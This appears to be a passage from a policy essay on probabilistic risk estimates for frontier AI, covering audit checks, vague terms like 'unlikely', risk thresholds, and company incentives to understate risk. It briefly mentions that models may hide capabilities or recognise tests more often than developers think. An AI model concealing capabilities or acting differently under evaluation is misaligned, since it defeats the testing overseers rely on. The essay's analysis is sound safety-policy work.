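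Cotra is persuasive about overall estimates of risk, which an auditor could do little more than endorse or question, but less so about audits in general. An auditor doesn't need a theory of misalignment to check whether classifiers are running in every system, or whether a test environment is connected to the internet. With deterministic checks like these, auditors could have found the missing biological classifiers and the misconfigured tests much sooner. Companies could start such checks in January.

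### Uncertainty that reaches the decision

Anthropic meets part of the last condition, because its risk report has a section on limitations. In it, the company acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. These are some of the most important uncertainties, but words such as "unlikely" make it hard to see how much the uncertainties affect the conclusion.

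One reader may reasonably take "unlikely" to mean one chance in ten, and another one in four. If a catastrophe requires three independent events and a company calls each of them unlikely, the first reader will conclude that the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 and the second that it is one in 64.

Some capability thresholds have the same problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* quotes one from Magic, a small AI developer, about a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Magic gives numbers for the time and budget but describes the probability that this person could break critical infrastructure only as "a substantial chance."

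Numerical estimates would have ranges too wide to draw a clear line. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, expect that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce "a very broad plausible range". They recommend building margins of safety into thresholds and aiming for "good, not perfect" ones. In the four-factor example, to keep the top of its 90 percent range within 10⁻⁴, a company would have to lower its median to 10⁻⁶. It could do this with better filters that let a tenth as many groups through, provided it was at least as certain about them as about the old ones.

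### Estimating now or waiting

None of the attempts so far meets all five conditions, and none comes close for catastrophic harms. Developers could still learn from making estimates. Hanauer supported the AEC's first PRA for that reason despite his doubts about the method, and the study's rankings proved more useful than its absolute numbers.

AI risk models can produce rankings too. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* gives the example of an attacker who has to move through large codebases to reach a target. If attackers without AI nearly always fail at that step, a model that helps with it adds far more risk than one that helps with a step they already find easy, so researchers know which ability to test. In the biological weapons example, halving the share of groups that get past the filters halves the total risk, whatever the other three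 factors are. A company could therefore compare the value of better filters and user vetting without knowing whether the risk is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻³.

Estimates also force people to state their assumptions. A critic who thinks Anthropic assumed too low a rate of terrorist attacks when it set limits for the Claude Opus 4 trial can recalculate the limits with a higher rate. A criterion worded as "significantly help" is much harder to dispute. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a risk threshold in advance can stop a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing the result.

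They also recognise that the main danger is the incentive a risk threshold gives companies to produce artificially low estimates. The people who estimate the four factors may work for a company that has spent billions of dollars on the model, and each could understate a figure without saying anything demonstrably false. If all four factors are half what they should be, their product is 16 times too low. General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion for failed control rods shows how far a company's number can differ from what outside experts believe.

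Waiting for better data would avoid false precision, but companies are already releasing models, and every release involves some judgment about how likely harm is. False precision is dangerous mostly when an estimate is treated as a pass mark. A company could get much of the benefit of probabilistic estimates with less of that danger by publishing them as ranges and using them to rank safeguards and check where its capability thresholds should be.

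It would also make sense to treat high and low estimates differently. If a company with every incentive to find a low number still gets a mean above its limit, that is a good reason to strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. A mean below the limit is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.
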